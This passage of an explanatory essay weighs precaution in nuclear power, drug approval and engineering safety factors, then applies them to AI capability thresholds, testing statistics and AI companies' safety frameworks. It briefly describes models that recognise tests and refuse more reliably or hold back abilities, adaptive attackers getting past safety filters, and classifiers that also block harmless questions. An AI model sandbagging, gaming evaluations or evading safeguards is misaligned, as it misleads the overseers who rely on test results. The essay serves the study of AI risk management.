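The selection could bias the result either way. Critics of regulation had good reason to put forward their best examples, so the weakness of so many of them suggests that strong examples are uncommon. But critics can only cite cases they have heard of, and they are unlikely to hear of a product that a company abandoned at the design stage because approval looked too difficult.

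A measure can address a real danger and still do more harm than good if people replace the restricted product with something worse. The review's definition of a false alarm also leaves out this important kind of failure.

### Nuclear shutdowns in Japan and Germany

Hansen and Tickner rejected nuclear power as an example of a false alarm, partly because critics had ignored radioactive waste and the cost of building plants. They also pointed out that American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 nuclear projects by late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island. They mentioned the complaint that the United States came to depend on fossil fuels instead, but didn't estimate how many people those fuels killed. Two groups of economists later made similar estimates for Japan and Germany.

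After the Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011, Japan's other reactors were shut down for years. Utilities burned fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose, most in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) uses these regional differences to estimate how the higher prices affected health. Households used less electricity, and more people died in very cold weather. The estimate is at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities that hold a little over a quarter of Japan's population. The accident itself led to about 1,232 deaths, nearly all connected with the evacuation rather than radiation.

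Neidell and his co-authors concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The journal version has a more neutral title, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021).

The comparison doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake. Stopping the other reactors could only prevent a future accident, so the 1,280 deaths should be compared with the expected deaths from a second accident, a number that nobody knows. Most of the deaths attributed to the first accident also came from a precaution, the evacuation of people to protect them from radiation. The estimate of 1,280 is conservative in one respect, because it leaves out deaths from air pollution caused by the replacement fuels.

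Germany closed a large part of its nuclear capacity within months of the Fukushima accident and more over the following years. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) puts the social cost at €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly the value of lives lost to pollution from burning fossil fuels. A 2019 version had estimated 1,100 extra deaths and about $12 billion a year, so the cost estimate fell considerably before publication.

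The three economists compared the phase-out with a Germany in which the reactors kept running. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) explains that they trained a machine learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output under given market conditions, then ran it with and without the closures. Coal and net imports replaced most of the lost output, even after the economists allowed for faster investment in renewables. That allowance is a judgment, and if the phase-out sped up the building of wind and solar farms by more than they assumed, its true cost was lower than they estimated.

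WePlanet, a campaign group, estimated in 2026 that the closure of 17 reactors caused 24,000 premature deaths, or 30 per terawatt-hour of lost electricity. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that fossil fuels, almost entirely coal, replaced nearly all of the 800 terawatt-hours lost. If clean sources had replaced half of the output, the same calculation would give 12,000 deaths.

Germany's nuclear phase-out also reduced the risk of an accident, but Jarvis and his co-authors say that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to conclude that the phase-out was worth it. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a severe accident would cost €200 billion, a little more than the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. The phase-out costs €3 to €8 billion a year, so it pays for itself only if the closed reactors would otherwise have had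 at least a 1.5% to 4% chance of such an accident every year.

By 2011 the world's civil reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, with two accidents of the highest severity. At that rate, ten reactors would have one such accident about every 700 years, a yearly risk of 0.14%. Two accidents are too few to give a precise frequency, and the calculation leaves out nuclear waste. But the gap is about tenfold even at the lower end, so even a fairly large error would not close it.

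### Drug approval after thalidomide

The longest-running debate about the downsides of caution concerns medicines. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. About 10,000 babies worldwide had severe malformations, typically of the arms and legs. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data and never approved the drug.

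Congress responded in 1962 by tightening the law, although the old law had just worked. Manufacturers now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and applications no longer succeeded automatically if the FDA did not object in time.

The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the 1962 law had hurt patients. Companies introduced about 40 new chemical compounds a year as medicines in the decade before the law and about 16 a year in the period after it. Peltzman used the growth of the drug market before 1962 to forecast how many new medicines would have appeared without the law, and the forecast stayed near the old level. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all their drug spending.

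A forecast of this kind cannot separate the law's effects from those of everything else that changed after 1962. Chemists may have already found the easy drugs, and thalidomide had frightened companies as well as legislators. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. The American law could therefore account for a halving, which is serious but much less than Peltzman suggested. Britain is an imperfect comparison, though, because it had also begun to screen new drugs after thalidomide.

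Peltzman had also argued that few ineffective drugs reached the market before 1962, because doctors soon stopped prescribing them. But the FDA later had experts review the drugs it had approved under the old law, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many of the drugs that the new law kept off the market were therefore probably ineffective too.

Later evidence concerns the speed of approval rather than the standard of proof. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to new drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. The second figure omits harm from drugs that stayed on the market, so the total loss could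 be higher. Still, much of the harm from caution seems to have come from a shortage of staff, which a government can fix without lowering its standards.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

None of these cases is similar enough to AI to settle how cautious a regulator should be, but four features help to decide which is the better guide.

Precautions in these industries differ in whether people can reverse the harm and whether they can reverse the precaution. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and a 2022 United Nations assessment expected the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066. Releasing an open-weight AI model is similarly hard to reverse, but a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, much as a manufacturer can withdraw a medicine. Congress repealed the saccharin warning in 2000, whereas nobody can cheaply restart a nuclear reactor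 that engineers have begun to dismantle. Postponing a model's release is closer to the saccharin warning, provided that the rule says what would end the delay.

The ozone treaty is a poor model for AI in one respect, because it dealt with a slower problem. Thirteen years passed between the first warning and the signing, and reviews every four years were frequent enough for a problem that grew by a few percent a year. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. An AI regulator's position is closer to that of the officials in the swine flu programme, who had months to decide, but that is also the case where haste did the most damage. It is a reason to prefer measures that officials can prepare in advance and hold in reserve, like the stockpile that Ford's advisers turned down.

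The available substitutes explain much of why precaution did more harm in some of these cases than in others. Hansen and Tickner note that the delay over food irradiation did consumers little harm, because clean factories and good hygiene achieve much the same result. Germany, by contrast, replaced nuclear power largely with coal. If a regulator blocks the model that finds flaws in water plant software, engineers may go back to checking the code by hand, which is slow but safe. They may also download a rival model with weaker safeguards, in which case the precaution makes matters worse. Sunstein had this trade-off in mind, and the regulator can investigate it before acting by finding out what the engineers would use instead.

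The last feature is whether anyone can trace harm to its source. Thalidomide caused such unusual malformations that doctors identified it as the cause within about four years of its going on sale. Air pollution kills far more people, but, as Deschenes observes, it is hard to attribute their illnesses to a particular power plant, which may be one reason the phase-out stayed popular. Harm from AI could be easy or hard to trace. A chatbot's bad medical advice may survive in a saved conversation, but a saboteur who had a model's help may leave the same traces in a water plant's computers as one who worked alone. A regulator who waits for proven cases of such sabotage could wait a long time even while it is happening. Harm from caution is just as hard to trace, because when a water main bursts, no investigator will learn that an engineer would have found the flaw with a model's help.

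## How is a safety margin calculated?

The water regulator left a gap of 20 tasks between expected harm at 60 and required action at 40. It could have chosen a gap of 5 or 35, and an engineer who loses a useful tool because of the gap may fairly ask why it chose 20. Aircraft and food regulators have answered such questions for decades. Their methods only partly suit AI, mainly because AI capabilities keep growing, unlike the strain on an aircraft wing.

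### Factors of safety

The factor of safety is the load a structure can bear divided by the load it has to bear. A cable that breaks at 15 tonnes and has to lift 10 has a factor of 1.5. US and European rules for large aircraft generally use the same factor. Designers work out the heaviest load they expect the aircraft to meet in service, and the structure must hold 1.5 times that load without failing. The extra half covers surprises such as a weak batch of metal or a mistake in the calculations. The factor is a convention, not derived from a probability, and it has lasted because aircraft built to it rarely break up and a much higher factor would make them too heavy. Lift cables, whose weight matters less, often have a factor of about ten.

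Toxicologists divide the highest dose that did laboratory animals no observable harm by 100 to get the amount that people can eat every day. One factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than most. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in rats, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult.

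These factors of 10 are conventions too, but regulators can replace them when they learn more. With good data from people, regulators can drop the first factor and raise the limit tenfold. Part of the margin therefore exists because data are missing, and a company that wants a smaller margin can fund research to fill the gap.

### The reliability index

Neither factor reflects how much the load and the strength vary in the case at hand. Structural engineers allow for this variation with the reliability index, β:

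β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

Here μR is the average capacity of the structure and μS is the average load on it. The standard deviations σR and σS measure how far each typically is from its average. The top of the fraction is the average margin and the bottom is the typical error in that margin, so β is the number of typical errors by which the margin would have to shrink from its average for the structure to fail.

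If a structure has an average capacity of 150 and an average load of 100, its margin is 50. If capacity and load are independent, with standard deviations of 15 and 20, the standard deviation of the margin is √(225 + 400) = 25. Dividing 50 by 25 gives a β of 2. If capacity and load are also normally distributed, the structure fails about 2.3% of the time. Doubling both standard deviations halves β to 1 and raises the chance of failure to about 16%, although the factor of safety is still 1.5.

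| | Average capacity | Average load | Standard deviations | Factor of safety | β | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 150 | 100 | 15 and 20 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Twice the uncertainty | 150 | 100 | 30 and 40 | 1.5 | 1 | 16% |
| Twice the uncertainty, stronger structure | 200 | 100 | 30 and 40 | 2 | 2 | 2.3% |

Real structures are much safer than this. Aircraft designers apply their safety factor of 1.5 to the heaviest expected load, not the average one, and European building standards set a target β of about 3.8 over fifty years, or one failure in roughly 14,000. But nobody can simply borrow 1.5 for AI because, as the table shows, someone who knows half as much about the load needs a larger factor to be equally safe.

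Some regulators directly limit the probability of an accident. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that US nuclear operators must show that the risk of core damage is below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that the risk of a large radioactive release is below one in a million. The French limit on core damage is ten times stricter. British regulators rely less on numbers and ask operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit.

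The calculated probability of an accident can be too low. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years with two accidents of the highest severity, or one for every 10,000. That rate is about a hundred times the American limit for a large radioactive release, though neither accident happened at an American plant.

### A trigger for an AI model

For AI, a model's capability corresponds to the load, and the level at which experts expect harm corresponds to the capacity. The basic calculation is simple, but there is no standard formula for the gap between the two, even though the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a margin and some developers have set their own buffers.

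Suppose a developer's experts expect serious harm from any model that can score 80 on a test of a dangerous ability. The developer's newest models gain about 3 points a month, and it runs the test every four months. A model that scores just under 80 today could therefore have a successor that scores about 12 points higher before the next test.

The developer also has to allow for weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test, and past experience suggests that the developer's testers fall about 6 points short of what a determined outsider could achieve. Finally, the test has a limited number of questions, so the score has a standard error of 2 points. Multiplying that by 1.645 gives an allowance of 3.3 points, which is enough in 95% of cases. The trigger for stronger safeguards is then:

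80 − (3 × 4) − 6 − 3.3 = 58.7

A model that scores just under 58.7 might have a true capability of 68, and its successor would reach 80 just as the next test is due.

This calculation assumes that the developer can switch on the safeguards the same day. If it needs two months to build them, it should subtract 6 more points. A developer that finds its margin too restrictive could probably fix this most easily by testing every month, which would cut the allowance for growth from 12 points to 3 and raise the trigger to 67.7. If the same figures applied to the water regulator's test, its margin of 20 would be slightly too small.

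The allowance for elicitation is the hardest to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) discusses a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Performance rose by up to 59% when testers let models process 100 million tokens (chunks of text) instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. A developer with a small testing budget will therefore underestimate what a well-funded saboteur could get out of the same model. The developer can measure part of this gap by repeating a few tests with ten times the budget, but that won't reveal tricks its testers haven't thought of.

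### When simple addition is too cautious

Adding up the allowances assumes that everything goes wrong at once. Suppose the developer decides on review that its allowances of 12 points for growth over four months and 6 points for elicitation shortfall were already bad-case figures, and that the most likely figures are 9 and 4.

The developer should still subtract the 9 and the 4 in full, because it expects to lose those points every time. That leaves possible overruns of 3, 2 and 3.3 points. If these are independent, they will rarely all occur together, so the developer can combine them the way the reliability index combines its deviations. This gives √(3² + 2² + 3.3²), or about 4.9 points instead of their sum of 8.3, and raises the trigger from 58.7 to 62.1.

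Simple addition is right when the errors share a cause. For example, a new training method might both speed up growth and make the testers' usual techniques a poor guide to what the model can do. A shared cause like this seems quite likely in practice, so a developer who wants to use the square root should give a reason to think the errors are independent.

The example also treats the danger level of 80 as certain, which no real danger level is. If the experts' estimate could be 8 points too high, the square root grows to about 9.4 and the trigger falls to 57.6. This added uncertainty more than cancels what the developer gained from the more refined calculation.

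### How a growth estimate can fail

The figure of 3 points a month is a forecast, and a recent example gives some idea of how such forecasts can be wrong. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data from 1 September 2026, it found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year for two years. It projected from this trend a score of 168 for early November, with a 90% chance that a record-setting model at that date would score between about 164 and 174.

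Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave the model a score of 174. That is 6 points above the line, or about five months early, and at the edge of the range.

Some of the difference may come from changes in the index. Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while the newsletter gave it 169. Comparing scores published at the same time is safer. In the November figures, Fable 5.2 was 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder. A developer who trusted the trend and tested every four months would have set aside 4.7 points for growth, so this one release would have used up the whole allowance. Planning for the top of Epoch AI's range would have required 6 more points and just about covered it.

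In the hypothetical example, if the forecast is wrong and growth doubles to 6 points a month, the correct trigger is 46.7. A model that scored 58 would have passed the old trigger, and its successors could reach 80 after about two months, halfway to the next test.

A worse failure came in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best scores of older models had been rising by about 6 points a year. In December 2024 the trend line for those models was at 134.3, and the top of its 90% range was about 139, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the break earlier, in April 2024, and estimates that the best score began rising 90% faster.

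The scatter of past results around a trend is a poor guide to results after someone invents a new method. A developer can reduce this problem by testing its models whenever it changes how it trains them, as well as on fixed dates.

A general score can rise faster without an equal rise in danger. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points overall but trailed it by 3 on software engineering, which matters more to someone worried about sabotage. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two top-scoring models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. So the November scores are good evidence that a growth forecast can fail, but they are only weak evidence of how much closer any particular harm has come.

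### What a clean test result proves

A developer whose model crosses the trigger needs to know whether its safeguards work. If it builds a filter to block requests for help with attacks, and testers send 300 such requests without getting one through, the filter's true failure rate could still be about 1%.

If a filter fails with probability p, the chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate consistent with n trials without a failure at 95% confidence. This is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 trials, the rate is 1%, at which the filter would let through about 100 of every 10,000 dangerous requests. To support a failure rate of one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

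The same reasoning is useful for tests of dangerous abilities, where developers often run very few trials. Anterola and colleagues list three models that never completed the 32-step attack and put their success rates below 5%. One model had 15 attempts and the other two had 10 each. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% (the rule of three, which is only approximate for small samples, would give 30%). It takes 59 failures in a row to bring that upper limit below 5%. These models completed only 11 to 16 of the steps on average, so their success rates may well have been that low, but 10 or 15 failures are too few to establish it.

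Adaptive attackers undermine the rule because their attempts aren't independent. They vary the tricks that nearly worked and tell each other when one succeeds. A filter that used to fail 1% of the time may then fail nearly every time. Even an attacker who learns nothing has a 95% chance of getting through a filter with a 1% failure rate at least once in 300 attempts. The testers' own trials may not be independent either. If their 300 requests are rewordings of ten basic ideas, the results may provide little more evidence than ten trials would.

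The rule also assumes that the filter or model behaves in the test as it will in use, which may not be true if the model can recognise tests. A model that refuses dangerous requests more reliably when it detects a test will make its safeguards look better than they are, and one that holds back its abilities will look less dangerous than it is. Running 30,000 tests doesn't remove this error if the model recognises all of them. Testers have to make the test harder to distinguish from real use or find other evidence, such as how the safeguards perform after release.

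### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

All these calculations start from a level at which experts expect harm. Anterola and colleagues try to determine that level by estimating how much damage a model would add. For each kind of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year, the share that succeed, and the average harm from a success. The damage a model adds is the total with it minus the total without it.

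One calculation, for example, assumes 80 million phishing attempts a year to steal passwords. One in ten succeeds and costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. It also assumes that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would cause 20% more attempts, and that 12% of the additional attempts would succeed. That adds $19.2 billion. Across ten kinds of attack, the added damage comes to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public service.

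Access makes a large difference to the estimate:

| Who can use the model | Estimated added damage per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the parameters published | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a public service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, an amount they take from a California law's definition of catastrophic risk. Staying below that amount would require safeguards that cut harmful use to about 1.5% of its level under open public access. The comparison is loose because the law refers to damage from one incident, while the estimates cover a year of mostly small crimes.

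The inputs are also weak, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. The global cost of cybercrime without AI, which anchors the model, could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the success rates and the effects of access controls themselves, as illustrations. They leave out any help AI gives defenders. For the most important step, a full break-in to a company network, they have two estimates of the success rate, 8.4% and 60%, and no explanation for the gap.

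The conclusion about public access is fairly robust. The estimated damage is proportional to the assumed number of extra attacks, so that number would have to be about 68 times too high for the actual total to be below $1 billion. The low figure for vetted users is much less certain because it depends on how well companies can keep criminals out, and nobody has published good data on that.

A bigger difficulty is that the calculation doesn't show where to set a threshold. By the same method, a model that never completes the 32-step attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, about fifty times the reference amount. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed threshold on the fact that no model had completed the whole attack before 2026. They want stronger safeguards as soon as a model does so at least occasionally. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two attempts out of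 ten, and Mythos Preview in six.

One rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that the decision doesn't depend on one lucky run. This requirement has no effect, because a single success in any number of attempts already puts the lower end above zero. The more serious risk is missing a capable model. A model with a true success rate of one in five has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row.

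The threshold has no safety margin either, since it takes effect only once the dangerous ability has appeared. The published results are enough to calculate one. Anthropic's best models completed an average of 11 steps in November 2025, 16 in February 2026 and 22 in April, when the first full successes came. They gained about 2.5 steps a month, or 10 steps between tests four months apart. Subtracting 10 from 22 gives a trigger of 12 steps, which the February model would have crossed two months before any model completed the attack. This calculation relies on hindsight, but it doesn't require an estimate of damage in dollars.

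### Thresholds for biology and for automated research

Anterola and colleagues could not derive a numerical safety margin for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages and multiply the chances of success at each, so help with planning barely raises the overall chance while the laboratory work remains very hard. Having more than one way to complete a stage improves the attackers' odds. For example, two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one works. But sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened, so there are too few cases to check expert guesses against.

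Small trials can't reliably show whether a model that scores close to a safety limit has crossed it. In Anthropic's tests, people who had help from Claude Opus 4 wrote laboratory protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those of people without it. With Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just under the limit of 2 that the company had set in advance. Testers judged the next model slightly less helpful, perhaps because it recognised the test. The company published no margin of error with these figures, and with so few participants the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. A rule that allowed for sampling error would have treated a score of 1.97 as over the limit.

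Automated AI research calls for a different approach, because faster progress could worsen many dangers at once. Anterola and colleagues start from thresholds that companies have already accepted. OpenAI's threshold refers to progress at five times the normal speed for several months, and Anthropic's to double speed over a year. If "several" means three, the two are equivalent, because each adds 12 months of progress beyond the normal amount. Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of progress at five times the trend for at least three months.

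Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the earlier trend on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, well short of the threshold of five. Epoch AI's trend is 14 points a year, so crossing the threshold would take a gain of 17.5 points in three months. The 5-point jump in November 2026 was far below that. Anterola and colleagues point out that the threshold is backward-looking, because by the time anyone can measure three months of such progress, the resulting models already exist. They defend it as a minimum that every company should be able to accept, and companies remain free to set a lower threshold.

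### Problems that the methods leave open

Nuclear engineers can estimate very small probabilities because they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. They draw each failure as a tree of smaller faults, estimate how likely each fault is, and combine the results. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this method doesn't work for general-purpose AI without major changes, because nobody can list in advance what such a system might do or how people might use it. A safety margin calculated from known dangers doesn't account for abilities that nobody thought to test.

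Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found unresolved questions at nearly every step of risk modelling, from how to structure a model to who should maintain it. Writers on catastrophic AI risk have produced detailed scenarios but have few ways to assign probabilities to them. They could use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects that analysts can update as evidence arrives. It can represent errors that depend on each other, which simple addition and the square root both handle badly. But it needs many probabilities, which experts are often poor at estimating. The EU's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what that is.

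In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) distinguish gaps in knowledge from failures to use existing knowledge, and both from conflicts between AI companies' practices and established risk management. How the acceptable level of risk is set may be an example of such a conflict. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries a government agency usually sets this level and companies have to prove that they meet it, whereas AI developers have mostly set their own. No formula can determine the level, because it depends on how much risk the public is willing to accept for the benefits.

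Other gaps can be closed without new science. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A developer could start that list long before anyone agrees on how to calculate the probabilities.

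## Have AI companies kept the margins they set themselves?

AI companies' safety frameworks consist largely of if-then promises. If tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or, for the most dangerous capabilities, before it develops the model further. A company can build freely while its models are far from the threshold, and its engineers know in advance which safeguards they will need.

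The promise matters most when the safeguards aren't ready in time, because a company that carries on without them gains nothing from having set its threshold early. In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

### The buffers in the first frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It set its margin in effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic promised to run new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements such as better fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks). The tests had to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous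 level. A model just short of the warning level could therefore grow fourfold before the next tests and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level, which left some time to run the tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, fourfold growth takes about seven and a half months and sixfold growth almost ten, so the extra factor of 1.5 added about two months.

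Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had similar figures. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with a buffer large enough to cover the gap between tests.

Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024, after 13 months, and doubled the interval between tests from three months to six. It said that the frequent deadlines had forced its teams to put speed ahead of better testing, and that nobody could yet predict exactly how large a buffer should be. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

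The three days hardly matter, but the missing buffer does, because it meant that the margin in that domain was stated but not applied. Engineers who are unsure about a load use a larger safety factor. Anthropic, which was right that growth is hard to forecast, instead replaced its factor with a general duty to show that its models were "sufficiently far" from the thresholds.

By the end of 2025, Anthropic's framework was the only one that set the interval between tests in both time and compute, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Version 3.4 of the framework no longer mentions a compute interval. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

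### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic's policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that crossed certain thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in earlier models. When it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it had not established that the model had the ability, but it could no longer rule it out. In one trial, people who had the model's help wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. Anthropic therefore activated the ASL-3 protections.

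For users, the main change was a set of classifiers, AI systems that monitor conversations as they happen and block help with such weapons. Most people had no reason to notice them, but they also blocked some harmless questions. Customers with legitimate needs could apply for an exemption. Anthropic also made the model's parameters harder to steal, for instance by limiting how fast data can leave its systems.

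Eight days before the ASL-3 requirements took effect, Anthropic loosened one of them. The previous text required security against sophisticated insiders, except the most sophisticated ones working for a state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the classifiers than from theft by an employee. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but the change meant that the company avoided finding out whether it could have met the original requirement.

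Nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was either high or low. In Hansen and Tickner's classification of alleged false alarms, the activation would be an unsettled case.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Under OpenAI's framework, a model crosses the "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the new system could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution. It had reported earlier that another product, deep research, was close to the threshold. OpenAI added monitors that could stop a conversation about biological threats, and could ban users who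 kept trying. In August it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

Both companies accepted burdens to prevent a harm they couldn't show was likely. But their safeguards were ready, so neither had to choose between following its framework and releasing on time.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did.

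Anthropic's pledge always had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the first version, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, a footnote let it do so in a fairly ordinary competitive situation, when a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

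Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the pledge. The company's main reason was that the danger to the public depends on every developer. It argued that if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

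Its second reason was that the old policy gave everyone involved a strong incentive to conclude from the tests that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds. Some of the required safeguards did not exist, so a finding that the model had crossed it could have forced Anthropic to stop work for months or years. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 against a limit of 2, which shows how much could depend on a small difference.

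The same problem arose with automated research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that it was becoming hard to be confident without relying on subjective judgments. Two weeks later it removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy. In May 2025 Anthropic had activated safeguards because it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. This time it did not treat the threshold as crossed, though it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that probably contained much of what the required case would have.

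Version 3.0 kept the ASL-3 protections and added two kinds of document:

- Risk reports assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff can use, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify continuing.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated safety goals. They are public but not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress.

One of Anthropic's goals was to build a system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was a research problem in which Anthropic had only "moderate confidence", though a company that sets its own goals can reach more of them by choosing ones it expects to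 reach.

### The critics of the new policy

Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause by a leading developer would have been a credible warning to governments because of the sacrifice involved, while a report admitting high risk will attract much less attention. They also point out that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the pledge was binding, and argue that if the problem is collective action, the company should campaign harder for regulation.

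Williams and Freund compare three things Anthropic could have done about a requirement it was unable to meet. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have used the exception, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own contribution to the danger was small. Or it could have admitted beforehand that it would probably not pause. They prefer the admission, and they are right as far as honesty goes. But an admission doesn't reduce the danger, and it makes it easier for other companies to give up similar promises.

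By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic's decision can't explain all of these changes, since OpenAI's framework already allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them.

The strongest public criticism came on 18 November 2026, in an open statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped pledge, and they counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which also criticised Anthropic for racing to build such AI. Around the same time, shortly before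 its initial public offering, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

Anthropic also had the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, a C+. This is consistent with the statement, because a company can be more careful than its competitors and still not be careful enough.

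### What the newer frameworks promise

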